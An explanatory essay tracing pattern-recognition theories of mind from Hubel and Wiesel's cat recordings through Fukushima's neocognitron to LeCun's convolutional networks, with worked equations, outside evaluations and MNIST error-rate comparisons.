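# Pattern-recognition theories of mind and the record of brain-inspired architectures

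## What the theories claim and how a system built on them can be judged

According to pattern-recognition theories of mind, intelligence consists largely of recognising patterns level by level. Simple detectors respond to small features of the input, such as a short edge in an image. Their outputs feed detectors of larger patterns, and so on up to objects, words and ideas. The idea dates from the late 1950s. Kunihiko Fukushima used it for the neocognitron, a layered network for recognising shapes. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta, used it for a series of models of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made it the basis of a general theory of mind.

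Systems of this kind are brain-inspired architectures, meaning learning systems whose designers justify the structure or the learning rule by facts or theories about the brain. Such a system can work well for reasons unrelated to the brain, so judging it requires knowing both whether it worked and which part of it was responsible.

### Simple and complex cells

In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They shone spots of light into the eye, as others had done when studying the retina, and made almost no progress for about a month. Hubel's Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), describes how this changed by accident. As they were pushing a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector, a cell suddenly fired in a rapid burst. It was responding to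 the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of orientations.

Hubel and Wiesel published *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959) and then a much fuller paper, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). A cell's receptive field is the part of the input it responds to, which here is a patch of the retina. They classed 233 of the 303 cortical cells in the 1962 series as "simple" and the other 70 as "complex". A simple cell's receptive field has strips where light excites the cell alongside strips where light inhibits it. The cell responds best to a slit of light that just covers an excitatory strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakens or abolishes the response,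 and diffuse light has little effect because excitation and inhibition cancel. Complex cells also need a line at a particular angle, but its exact position within the receptive field matters far less.

To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme. Signals reach the visual cortex from the lateral geniculate body, a relay station whose cells respond best to round spots. In this scheme, several geniculate cells whose spots lie along a straight line all connect to one cortical cell. A slit of light along that line activates them all together, so the cortical cell behaves like a simple cell. Several simple cells with the same preferred angle but slightly shifted positions then connect to another cell. An edge at that angle anywhere in the area they cover activates at least one of them, so the cell they connect to behaves like a complex cell.

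The scheme therefore alternates two operations. One combines inputs and makes a cell more selective about what it responds to, while the other pools over neighbouring cells and makes it less sensitive to where the stimulus falls. Hubel and Wiesel saw that if complex cells fed cells of a still higher order, an animal could recognise a form anywhere on the retina without a separate detector for every form at every position.

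By 1965 they had added "hypercomplex" cells, which respond best to a line of limited length and less to a longer one. They first saw these cells in areas 18 and 19 of the cat's brain, outside the primary visual area, and took them to be the next stage. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, set out the resulting hierarchy: geniculate cells, simple cells, complex cells, then lower-order and higher-order hypercomplex cells. At each successive stage, cells tend to respond to more complicated features, over larger receptive fields, with less sensitivity to position.

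Hubel and Wiesel measured the cell types but guessed at the wiring between them. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of how the cortex transforms its input, and called their diagrams "tentative". Later findings cast doubt on parts of the scheme. Hubel noted in 1981 that monkeys have surprisingly few simple cells, given how many complex cells those would have to supply. Another researcher had also found cells that were sensitive to line length but otherwise just like simple cells, which undermined the idea that length-sensitive cells form a separate level. Fukushima conceded that the hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since some geniculate fibres run straight to complex cells, but he kept it as a picture of the main stream of information. The hierarchy that engineers borrowed was therefore a plausible hypothesis about the brain that already faced some contrary evidence.

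### Pandemonium

*Pandemonium*, by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge (1959), appeared in the same year as the first cat paper and independently described a hierarchy of detectors. Selfridge called the units "demons" and arranged them in four levels. The lowest level holds the input, and each unit on the second level computes one feature of it. The third level has one unit for each possible answer, which computes a weighted sum of the features. A single unit at the top picks the answer with the largest total. If the task is reading capital letters, a unit that detects a horizontal crossbar adds to the totals for both A and H, and units that detect slanted and upright strokes distinguish the two letters. The system learns by adjusting the weights, discarding feature units that contribute little, and making new ones by altering or combining the useful ones.

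Selfridge gave engineering reasons for the design. It is often easier to handle data in parallel, and to modify nearly independent modules than a machine in which every part interacts with every other. Oxford University Press' *Pandemonium*, a web page that accompanies a psychology textbook, attributes the model's fame partly to Selfridge's entertaining writing and partly to what scientists later learned about the primate brain. This makes it harder to credit neuroscience with the success of layered detectors, because Selfridge had reached a similar design without it.

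### One circuit everywhere

Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy concerns vision, and an idea from Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins, extended it into a theory of mind. In the 1950s he had found that neurons along a vertical line through the layers of the cortical area for touch respond to the same kind of stimulus, and he called such a group a column. In 1978 he proposed that columns throughout the neocortex process their input in qualitatively the same way. On this view there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and an area's function depends on what it connects to.

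Part of the support was anatomical. *The life of the cortical column*, Haueis's history of the concept, cites a count of about 110 neurons in a narrow cylinder of tissue almost everywhere anatomists looked in the cortex. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (Ferrier, 2014) collects a different kind of evidence from later experiments. When surgeons rerouted visual input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex developed an orderly map of the retina, and the grown animals responded to visual stimuli. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex often comes to respond to language.

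These results show that a patch of cortex can take on unfamiliar work, but not that every patch works alike, and the anatomy gives reasons for doubt. *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns* (Barbas, Zikopoulos and John, 2022) describes a gradual change in structure across each cortical system. The primary visual cortex has six sharply defined layers, while parts of the temporal pole lack the fourth layer, where sensory input mainly arrives in other areas. The column is also hard to define. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* points out that responses in the touch area shift abruptly about every 500 micrometres, yet stained tissue shows no boundary there. According to Haueis, most neuroscientists today would dispute that the cortex consists of uniform vertical units.

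A weaker version holds up better against these objections. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes it as a single template repeated broadly, with regional differences that come mostly from input, output, scale or training history. The paper also rejects this version, partly because patterns of gene expression differ between regions, which suggests that areas do not start out as blank processors. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) is more favorable to the idea. It treats the main cell types and their connections as largely conserved across areas and mammalian species, and takes this as a possible sign of a single algorithmic motif.

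Mountcastle proposed no algorithm for the shared operation, as *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model* (2025) notes. Even the word "algorithm" seems to be a later addition. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* traces it to Hawkins's reading of the 1978 essay, which uses only the phrase "processing function" for what is similar. Anyone who builds a system on Mountcastle's proposal has to invent the algorithm, so the proposal may still be true if the system fails.

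### Five claims that travel together

Writers in this tradition tend to present their view as a single package. It contains at least five claims:

- Recognition is hierarchical. A system recognises a large pattern by first recognising its parts.
- All thought is recognition. Planning, reasoning and language are the same process applied to more abstract patterns.
- The cortex runs one algorithm, whatever the area and whatever the input.
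- Learning is local. Each connection changes according to the activity of the units it joins, with no error signal from the output.
- Prediction over time is central. The cortex learns by anticipating what its input will be next.

The evidence for these claims is very uneven. Decades of recordings support hierarchy in vision, with the reservations above, but there is much less evidence that all thought is pattern recognition. In 1981 Hubel called it "a complete mystery" how the brain assembles the responses of cells in the visual cortex into the perception of even a line or a curve, and explaining how someone plans a journey would require much more. A defender can reply that each step of a plan involves recognizing a familiar kind of situation. That may be so, but defenders must then specify what kind of thinking would count against the theory, because otherwise it explains nothing in particular.

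Prediction has serious backing, though the word covers two ideas. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) reviews a 2012 proposal by Bastos and colleagues in which cells in the deep layers of one cortical area send predictions to the areas below, where they are compared with the incoming input. Such a prediction can concern the present input rather than the future. Hawkins and his co-workers mean something more specific. In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning...* (2017), they start from the premise that every sensory region predicts its constantly changing input, and derive the rest of their theory from it. They also acknowledge that Mountcastle's hypothesis remains controversial.

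None of the five claims implies the others, and a system can perform well while relying on only one of them. HMAX, a model of object recognition from 1999, alternates the two operations of the cat scheme. Ferrier reports that it rivalled both people and the best computer vision of its time at recognising objects at a glance. Its designers set the pooling connections by hand, so it does not explain how such connections could be learned, locally or otherwise. It has no feedback and does not represent sequences. Its pooling units have no obvious use outside vision, and it needs a separate mechanism, trained with labels, to recognise an object in a new pose or light. The success of HMAX is therefore evidence for hierarchy in fast vision, but not for or against the other four claims.

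### Two ways to learn

Most of these systems are networks of units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Training means presenting examples and adjusting the weights. Test error is the share of examples not used in training that the trained network gets wrong, so 30 wrong answers on 1,000 new images is a test error of 3%. The examples have to be new because a large network can memorise its training set and still do badly on anything else.

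Backpropagation trains a network by working backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. In a chain of two connections, for example, an input of 2 and a first weight of 0.5 give the middle unit a value of 1. A second weight of 3 then gives an output of 3, which is 1 too high if the right answer is 2. A small change in the second weight changes the output by the same amount, because the middle unit's value is 1. A small change in the first weight is multiplied by the input of 2 and then by the second weight of 3, so it changes the output by six times as much. The first weight therefore gets six times the correction. Lowering the first weight by 0.06 and the second by 0.01 brings the output down to about 2.63.

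The procedure needed the value of another weight and an error at the far end of the chain to correct the first weight. It is unclear how a connection in the brain could get either, which is usually why researchers want a local rule. Ferrier instead objects that the world provides no labels to learn from. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a network can use the next moment of its own input as the right answer.

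Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection whenever the units at both ends are active together. It needs neither labels nor errors. Suppose a unit fires when its weighted input reaches 1, and has three inputs, A, B and C, with weights 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. A and C together give 0.8, so the unit does not fire. When all three inputs occur at once, the total is 1.4, the unit fires, and the rule adds 0.1 to each weight. A and C together now give 1.0, so the unit fires without B. It has learned that the three inputs go together, without any check on whether this is useful.

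That last feature is the method's weakness in recognition. As Ferrier explains, two pictures of the same object in different positions can share fewer pixels than pictures of two different objects. In such cases, a rule that groups pictures by overlap will group the wrong ones.

### Four questions

A system can be judged by whether it works beyond toy data. Designers usually begin with small, clean examples that they made themselves, which is a reasonable way to find out whether a mechanism runs. Success on these examples is little evidence that the system can handle photographs or recorded speech, where the variation is far greater and the designer did not choose it to suit the model. Selfridge explicitly wrote that he did not claim to have a model that could learn to type from hearing speech.

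A system's score also has to be compared with that of a competing method, called the baseline. Getting 95% correct is unimpressive if a standard method gets 97%. The baseline has to be well tuned, meaning that researchers have put as much effort into its settings as into the new system's. They tend to spend far more time on their own design, and this alone can make it appear better.

A system should also be judged by whether anyone other than its makers has confirmed the result. The makers have a stake in the result, and they choose the task, the measure and when to stop adjusting the system. Outsiders do not have that stake, but if they fail to reproduce the result, it may be because they set up an unfamiliar system badly.

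The remaining question is whether the part taken from the brain contributed to the system's success. The direct test is an ablation, in which researchers remove that part, retrain the system, and compare the results. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, the system relied heavily on the part, and if it falls only to 94.8%, the success came from something else. Removing a part also makes the system smaller, which can itself reduce accuracy, so a fairer test replaces the part with an ordinary component of equal size. Even a large drop shows only that the part is useful, not that the brain uses it or that an engineer would have needed the brain to think of it.

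## The neocognitron, 1979 to 1988

Fukushima worked at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. In 1975 he had built a network called the cognitron, which taught itself to recognise shapes but responded to a letter it had learned as if it were a new pattern when the letter appeared in a different place. Most optical character readers similarly needed each character moved to a standard position before they could read it, which is difficult when the character is noisy or distorted.

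Fukushima presented early versions of a successor, the neocognitron, in 1979 and published the full design in 1980. He meant it both as a working hypothesis about the visual system and as a method for engineers.

### Stages, planes and shared weights

The network has an input layer followed by three stages. Each stage contains a layer of S-cells, which detect a feature at a particular place, and then a layer of C-cells, which respond if that feature occurs anywhere nearby. The names refer to Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. Learning changes only the connections into the S-cells.

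Every layer after the input consists of 24 cell-planes. A cell-plane is a sheet of cells that all detect the same feature, each at its own position. They detect the same feature because of weight sharing, which means that cells at different positions have the same connection strengths. If one S-cell in a plane gives the top-left pixel of its patch a weight of 0.3, every other S-cell in that plane does the same for its own patch.

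| Layer | Cells in each plane | Excitatory inputs to each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 × 16 (a single plane) | none |
| First S-layer | 16 × 16 | 5 × 5 pixels |
| First C-layer | 10 × 10 | 5 × 5 cells in one S-plane |
| Second S-layer | 8 × 8 | 5 × 5 cells in each of 24 C-planes |
| Second C-layer | 6 × 6 | 5 × 5 cells in one S-plane |
| Third S-layer | 2 × 2 | 5 × 5 cells in each of 24 C-planes |
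| Third C-layer | 1 | 2 × 2 cells in one S-plane |

The S-cells' window is always 5 by 5, but deeper layers have fewer cells, spaced further apart, so the same window covers more of the image. Each of the 24 cells in the last layer has a receptive field covering the whole input.

Weight sharing also greatly reduces the number of weights needed to describe the network. Ignoring the cells at the edges, the S-cells have about 1.13 million incoming excitatory connections, which share only 29,400 different weights.

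Fukushima illustrated the trained network with the letter A. One plane in the first stage detects the peak at the top of the letter, and other planes detect the places where the crossbar meets the two legs. An S-cell in the second stage receives signals from these planes through their C-cells and responds when the three features occur in roughly the right arrangement. It responds less if its patch also contains a feature that does not belong, such as a loose line end. In the last layer, a single cell responds to an A wherever it is. Since many letters contain the same strokes and corners, Fukushima expected the number of planes to grow much more slowly than the number of patterns to be recognised.

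### When an S-cell responds

Adding up weighted inputs is not enough to detect a feature, because a completely black patch would give a large total whatever the feature was. Each S-cell therefore also receives a signal from an inhibitory cell, which measures how much activity there is in the patch altogether. If x stands for the inputs from the patch, the inhibitory cell's output is

v = √(Σ c·x²)

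This is a root-mean-square average. The fixed weights c add up to 1 and are largest at the centre of the patch. The output of the S-cell is

u = r · φ[ (1 + Σ a·x) / (1 + (2r/(1 + r)) · b · v) − 1 ]

Here φ replaces any negative value with zero, the a's are the excitatory weights, and b is the weight of the inhibitory signal. The designer chooses the number r, which sets how selective the cell is and does not change with learning.

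When the network reinforces an S-cell, each excitatory weight a grows by q·c·x and the inhibitory weight b grows by (q/2)·v, where q is the speed of learning. Connections from active inputs therefore get stronger, and inhibition increases along with them.

These formulas make it possible to work out how closely an input has to match what the cell has learned. Suppose that the network has reinforced the cell N times with the same feature X, and ignore its small initial weights. Let V be the inhibitory cell's output for X. Each a is now N·q·c·X, and b is N·q·V/2. For a new input x, the fraction in the S-cell equation becomes

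(1 + N·q·Σ c·X·x) / (1 + (r/(1 + r)) · N·q·V·v)

Now define the similarity between the two patterns as s = Σ c·X·x / (V·v). This is a weighted cosine. It equals 1 when the new input is the learned feature, at any brightness, and 0 when the two have no active pixels in common. As N·q becomes large, the two 1's in the fraction stop mattering and it approaches ((1 + r)/r)·s. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by r gives the S-cell's output:

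u → φ[ (1 + r)s − r ]

The cell therefore responds only if s is greater than r/(1 + r). In *Artificial vision by multi-layered neural networks*, a review of the neocognitron's later development, Fukushima (2013) gives the same result with the threshold as the basic quantity instead of r. The 1980 simulations used r = 4 in the first stage, for a threshold of 0.8, and r = 1.5 in the other two, for a threshold of 0.6.

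More training strengthens the response but does not change the threshold. The fraction exceeds 1 under the same condition whether N is 1 or 1,000.

Suppose a first-stage cell has learned a vertical stroke of five pixels and, for simplicity, all the c's are equal. If one pixel of the stroke moves to a blank part of the patch, the other four still match, so s is 4/5. This is exactly the threshold for r = 4, so the cell does not respond. With r = 1.5, it would give half its full response.

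| Input | Similarity s | Output with r = 4 | Output with r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned stroke | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One extra pixel | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| One pixel missing | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| One pixel displaced | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two pixels displaced | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

A displaced pixel reduces the output more than a missing one because it both leaves a gap in the stroke and adds a pixel outside it. The outputs in the table are the limits approached with repeated reinforcement. With q = 1, the paper's first-stage value, the intact stroke gives 0.76 after 20 reinforcements and 0.94 after 100.

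The c's in the real network were unequal, so it mattered which pixel moved. Suppose the weights along the stroke are in the ratio 1:2:3:2:1, and an end pixel moves to another position with a weight of 1. Then s is 8/9, and even the strict cell gives 0.44. A change in the middle of the stroke lowers the response more.

If r is set too high, ordinary variation in handwriting stops the cells from responding, and if it is set too low, they respond to features that should be kept apart. Fukushima notes that judging by similarity alone makes a cell insensitive to the contrast and thickness of a line, which helps with clean characters, but that interference becomes serious when the background is noisy. His more recent versions subtract the inhibition instead of dividing by it.

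### What the C-cells add

If the whole stroke moves one pixel to the side, its similarity to the feature learned by the original S-cell falls to zero. A neighbouring S-cell in the same plane now receives the same input the first one did, and responds in its place. The C-cell above receives signals from both, so it keeps responding.

Let d stand for the fixed weights from a patch of S-cells to a C-cell, again largest at the centre, and let m be the average of Σ d·u over all 24 planes at that position. The C-cell's output is

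ψ[ (1 + Σ d·u) / (1 + m) − 1 ]

where ψ turns a positive number z into z/(α + z), and anything else into zero. Fukushima set α to 0.5. Suppose that Σ d·u is 1 in one plane and that the other planes are silent. The output is then 0.65. Doubling the input raises it only to 0.78, so it makes little difference whether one S-cell or several are active. If all 24 planes are equally active, the output is zero, because the division by 1 + m suppresses any plane that does not stand out from the rest.

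A single large C-cell patch would give all the tolerance to shift in one step, but it would also lose the arrangement of the parts. In Fukushima's example, such a network could still accept an A whose pieces had drifted so far that it was no longer an A. He instead allowed a little error at each stage. The peak of the A may move slightly relative to the crossbar at one stage, and the upper half of the letter relative to the lower half at a later one.

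Fukushima also describes the C-cells as blurring the activity of the S-cells. Two copies of a thin line, one pixel apart, do not overlap, but blurred copies overlap a great deal. Blurring the image itself would have the same effect but would lose fine detail. The neocognitron extracts the features before blurring, so it preserves their identity and loses some precision about their position.

### Learning without a teacher

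The 1980 network learned without digit labels or instructions about which features to detect. Its S-cells began with inhibitory weights of zero and weak excitatory weights, set so that each plane responded slightly more strongly to a different orientation. Training then had to divide the features among the network's 24 planes.

It did this by choosing "representatives". Fukushima grouped the S-cells of a layer into overlapping columns, each containing cells from all 24 planes with receptive fields in about the same place. When a pattern appears, the most active cell in each column becomes a candidate. The most active candidate in each plane becomes that plane's representative. The network reinforces the representative by the rule above and then gives every other cell in the plane the same change. A plane without a representative does not change.

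Suppose the input is a long vertical line. In a column near the top of the line, a cell in plane 7 outputs 0.3 and a cell in plane 12 outputs 0.2, so the cell in plane 7 is the candidate. In a column further down, the candidate is also in plane 7, with an output of 0.25. The cell that output 0.3 becomes the plane's representative, and all 256 cells of plane 7 in the first layer become better at detecting vertical lines. Plane 12 keeps its old weights, so it remains available for another feature. Fukushima later compared the representative to the seed from which a crystal grows.

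The learning rule for the representative cell is closely related to Hebbian learning. Copying its weights to other cells differs from Hebbian learning because a cell at the bottom of the image changes its weights when a cell at the top wins a competition, even if the bottom of the image was blank.

Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses kept to such a constraint as they developed, or by what mechanism they could. The evidence he offered was indirect. If an experimenter removes half of a fish's optic tectum, the part of its brain that receives signals from the eye, the regenerating nerve fibres form a compressed but orderly map of the whole retina on the remaining half. He told Asian Scientist, in *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, that this had inspired the seed cell. The experiments are a reasonable source of inspiration but weak support, because they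 show only that fibres can find their proper places, while weight sharing also requires cells in different places to acquire identical connections.

### The simulations of 1980

In the first simulation, Fukushima trained the network on the digits 0 to 4. He showed each digit 20 times at random positions, which made learning harder than a fixed position would have. After training, each digit activated only one cell in the last layer, and no two digits activated the same cell. Moving a digit did not change which cell it activated. The paper also shows selected examples of altered digits that the network recognised, including digits that were stretched, slanted, broken by gaps or marked with specks of noise.

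The second simulation used the letters X, Y, T and Z, which share parts. X and Y have the same upper half, for instance, and X and Z contain the same diagonal. The network learned to tell the four letters apart.

The third used all ten digits, which proved harder to learn. The network learned them only if Fukushima adjusted the parameters properly and presented the patterns "skillfully", and a small change in either had a critical effect on what it could recognise afterwards. He suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few for ten digits and presumed that a larger network would learn them reliably, but his computer did not have enough memory to try one.

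The same paper twice calls the neocognitron a "drastic solution" to the problem of shifted patterns. The claim is well founded for shift itself, because weight sharing and the C-cells provide tolerance to position whatever features the network has learned. The earlier cognitron, which learned by a similar rule but lacked both parts, failed on shifted patterns. Fukushima added both parts at once, so this comparison is only a rough ablation and cannot separate their effects.

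The neocognitron tolerates shifts in position imperfectly because each C-layer has fewer cells than the S-layer below it. Moving a pattern by one pixel therefore does not move the C-layer's activity by a whole number of cells. Later researchers usually called the network partially shift invariant.

Fukushima also predicted that engineers could "extremely improve" their pattern recognisers with the method, but the paper offers much less evidence for this. A character reader must recognise at least the ten digits, and the network's learning became fragile with that many patterns. The images were tiny, and he had made them himself. He gave no error rate on a separate test set and compared the network only with his own cognitron.

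Fukushima was more careful in his claims about the brain. Hubel and Wiesel had described no cells above the hypercomplex ones, so the upper stages of the neocognitron rested on his own extension of their hierarchy. He pointed to cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a higher visual area, which respond to shapes such as triangles or the silhouette of a monkey's hand almost regardless of position. He conceded that the original hierarchy did not fully hold, and left it to future work to bring the network into line with newer findings. His claim was also much narrower than the idea that all thought is pattern recognition. He did not consider the neocognitron a complete model even of pattern recognition in the brain. He thought it probably corresponded to the immediate recognition of familiar letters, and that deciphering an illegible one would need a different mechanism.

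### A teacher for handwritten numerals

In 1983 Fukushima, Miyake and Ito reported a larger, nine-layer network, which they simulated on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It recognised handwritten numerals, even considerably deformed ones. To achieve this, they gave up learning without a teacher, one of the main attractions of the 1980 design.

Lovell, Simon and Tsoi (1993), in *Improving the Performance of the Neocognitron*, describe how supervised training works in the network that Fukushima published in 1988. The trainer shows an S-cell several similar versions of a feature that it must learn to detect, and the learning rule, which is not backpropagation, points the cell's weights in the direction of the sum of those versions. The learned feature X in the derivation above is now a blend of examples that a person selected. A person also decides which features the network needs, a task that the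 competition between planes had handled badly with ten digits.

Only the layout and the C-cells survived the move to handwriting. In later versions, Fukushima returned to unsupervised learning for the middle stages, though with simpler rules. In the version he favoured by 2013, the network creates a new plane whenever all existing S-cells in an area are silent, copies the current input into that plane's weights, and never changes them again. He reports slightly better recognition with a slightly smaller network than under rules that keep adjusting the winner, so the repeated reinforcement that took up much of the 1980 paper was apparently not needed.

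### Selective attention

The networks described so far carry signals only upwards from the image. They have trouble with two overlapping digits because the features of both reach the upper stages together. *Hierarchical Data Processing System* (Fukushima, 1994), a European patent based on a 1985 application, describes a version with a second path that carries signals downwards.

Every S-cell and C-cell has a partner on the downward path. When a cell in the last layer responds to a 4, for example, it sends a signal down through these partners. Each C-cell receives input from many S-cells, so the downward signal continues only to positions where the upward S-cell is also active. The signal therefore retraces the route by which the network recognised the 4 and produces a picture of it at the bottom, in the same distorted shape as in the input.

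The downward signal also changes the upward one. C-cells gradually lose sensitivity, and a signal from their downward partners restores it. Cells that contributed to the 4 therefore stay active, while those that responded to the other digit fade. To move on to that digit, the system briefly interrupts the downward signal. The cells that had been receiving it become less sensitive, the others recover, and the system recognizes the second digit.

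A similar mechanism fills gaps. If the downward path indicates that a stroke should be present but no upward cell has detected it, another cell weakens the inhibition of the relevant S-cells. This lowers the similarity they require, so a faint trace of the stroke can activate them. If no cell in the last layer responds, the network lowers the requirement everywhere until one does.

The proposal addressed a practical need. Machines could not separate handwritten characters, so Japanese forms often had printed guides to keep the characters apart. The patent claims correct separation however deformed the characters are, but gives no supporting results. The design also has an obvious risk, since a network that relaxes its criteria for detecting an expected pattern can detect that pattern where it is absent.

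### What outside tests found

For years, few people outside Fukushima's group tested the neocognitron thoroughly. Lovell and colleagues thought this was mainly because it was so complex to simulate. They also complained that papers applying it often left out the parameter values, which could give the impression that the values did not matter.

Their own experiments suggested that they mattered a great deal. They tested a network with the structure and training features of the 1988 one on 400 handwritten digits. With weights that fell off from the centre of each patch, as Fukushima had specified, it classified 52.5% correctly and 26.25% wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Guessing would get about 10% right. With flat weights, it classified 60% correctly and 32.75% wrongly. About two thirds of its answers were right in both cases, so the centre-weighted patches made it answer less often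 without making its answers noticeably more accurate.

The selectivity r had a larger effect. When its value in the second stage was too low, the network put every digit in the same class and was wrong 90% of the time. With a different weighting of the patches and well-chosen values of r in the second and third stages, the error rate fell to 15.75%. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the values by their results on the test digits. The values that gave the fewest errors did not give the most correct answers.

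Outsiders can get poor results by setting up an unfamiliar system badly, especially when parameter values are missing, but a longer evaluation reached much the same conclusion. Lovell, Downs and Tsoi (1995) tried two methods of adjusting the selectivity and still could not match existing digit classifiers. They blamed the network's dependence on the supervisor, who has to choose both the selectivity and the training examples. Even with the better of the two methods, the network seemed to make poor use of the features that distinguish one digit from another. This is plausibly a consequence of the learning rule, which trains an S-cell to match a feature but does not favour features that help to tell a 3 from an 8.

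The same researchers were careful to criticize only Fukushima's implementation, not hierarchical feature extraction in general. A later experiment supports this distinction. In *An Alternative Approach for the Evaluation of the Neocognitron*, Steuer, Caleb-Solly and Smith (2001) kept the network's early layers and replaced the later ones with standard classifiers. The combination did better than both the complete neocognitron and the same classifiers without the early layers. The early features were evidently useful, and the weakness was in how the rest of the network learned to use them.

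## The same layout trained by backpropagation, 1989 to 2014

At AT&T Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, Yann LeCun and his colleagues kept most of the neocognitron's layout but changed how the network learned. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) called their arrangement "reminiscent of the Neocognitron" and said the notable difference was backpropagation. Such networks are now called convolutional networks, after the mathematical operation of sliding one small set of weights across an image.

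As in Fukushima's design, each unit in the new network has a small receptive field in the layer below, the units in a plane share their weights, and a layer that reduces the resolution follows each layer of feature detectors. The new network dropped the inhibitory cells, the selectivity setting r and the competition between planes. It learned instead from labelled examples, using an error signal that reached every weight.

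Backpropagation changes a detector only in ways that reduce the error at the output. If the network keeps confusing 3 with 8, training pushes some detectors to respond to the gaps on the left side of the 3. The neocognitron's learning rule does not favour features that distinguish one class from another in this way, as tests by Lovell and colleagues later suggested.

### Reading zip codes

The digits came from envelopes handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors had already located the zip codes and separated them into single digits, which is a hard problem in itself. Le Cun and colleagues scaled each digit to 16 by 16 pixels. They trained the network on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits, and tested it on 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits it had not seen.

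The first layer has four planes of 24 by 24 units, and each unit takes input from a 5 by 5 patch of the image. The second layer averages blocks of four neighbouring units, so its planes are 12 by 12. The third has twelve planes that detect more complex features, and the fourth averages again. Ten output units, one for each digit, receive signals from every unit in the fourth layer.

This network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters, 1,930 of which belong to the output units. The first layer of feature detectors has 104 parameters and the second has 512, so 616 adjustable numbers define every feature the network can detect.

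Weight sharing needs a small change to backpropagation. The procedure first calculates a correction for each connection as if it were independent, then adds up the corrections for all connections that share a weight. If the correction to a detector's weight is +0.03 at the top of the image and −0.01 at the bottom, every copy of that weight changes by +0.02. Every position therefore contributes to the change, whereas in the neocognitron a single winning cell determined it for the whole plane. The new rule is no more plausible as a brain mechanism, since distant cells still have to keep identical weights.

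Le Cun and colleagues justified the layout on statistical grounds, without appealing to the brain. They argued that a network with fewer free parameters is less able to memorise its training set, so it is more likely to do well on new digits, and that a feature useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere.

After 30 passes through the training data, which took about three days on a workstation, the network's test error was 3.4%. All of the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on those alone was about 4.6%. The researchers blamed about half of the errors on faulty cutting and another quarter on wrong labels. They had made this network by pruning an earlier one with about four times as many parameters. The earlier network, described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), got 5.0% of the handwritten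 test digits wrong.

The network had to reject 9% of handwritten digits to bring its error on the rest down to 1%. A post office can send the rejected digits to a person. The 9% figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test digits.

### LeNet-5 and its rivals

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues described LeNet-5, a larger network with 60,000 free parameters. They also assembled the MNIST dataset, which has 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. Census Bureau employees wrote half of the test digits, and high-school students wrote the other half. LeNet-5 got 0.95% of the test digits wrong. Adding 540,000 artificially distorted copies of the training digits reduced this to 0.8%, or 82 mistakes.

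The same paper reports tests of many other methods on these digits, including fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below.

| Method | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12% |
| Nearest neighbour, comparing raw pixels | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
| Fully connected network, layers of 1,000 and 150 hidden units | 2.95% |
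| LeNet-1, a small convolutional network | 1.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted training digits | 0.8% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined, with distorted training digits | 0.7% |

The fully connected networks come close to an ablation of the neocognitron's layout, because they learned by backpropagation from the same digits but without small receptive fields, shared weights or layers of reduced resolution. A lack of free parameters does not explain their higher error, since the network with 300 hidden units had roughly 240,000 and LeNet-1 had only about 2,600.

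The convolutional network's advantage over the network with 300 hidden units was smaller when a simple program first straightened slanted digits, which brought the latter's error rate down to 1.6%. The best support vector machine, which classifies an image by comparing it with selected training examples and has no hierarchy of features, matched LeNet-5's error rate but needed much more computation. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in these figures at about 0.1 percentage points. Their claim that convolutional networks outperformed every other technique therefore rested on a very small lead.

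A later result further weakens the case for the layout, at least for digits. In 2010, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory used graphics processors to train a plain network, without convolution, on distorted digits, and it set a new MNIST record with an error of 0.35%. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* takes this as a sign that better use of hardware mattered more than better algorithms. For small, centred digits, enough computation and varied examples could evidently make up for the missing layout. Convolutional networks from the same laboratory regained the record within two years.

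LeNet-5 was also used commercially, as the character recogniser in a system for reading the amounts on bank cheques that the NCR Corporation built into its machines. Banks considered such a system useful if it read half the cheques with less than 1% error and passed the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly at the same error rate.

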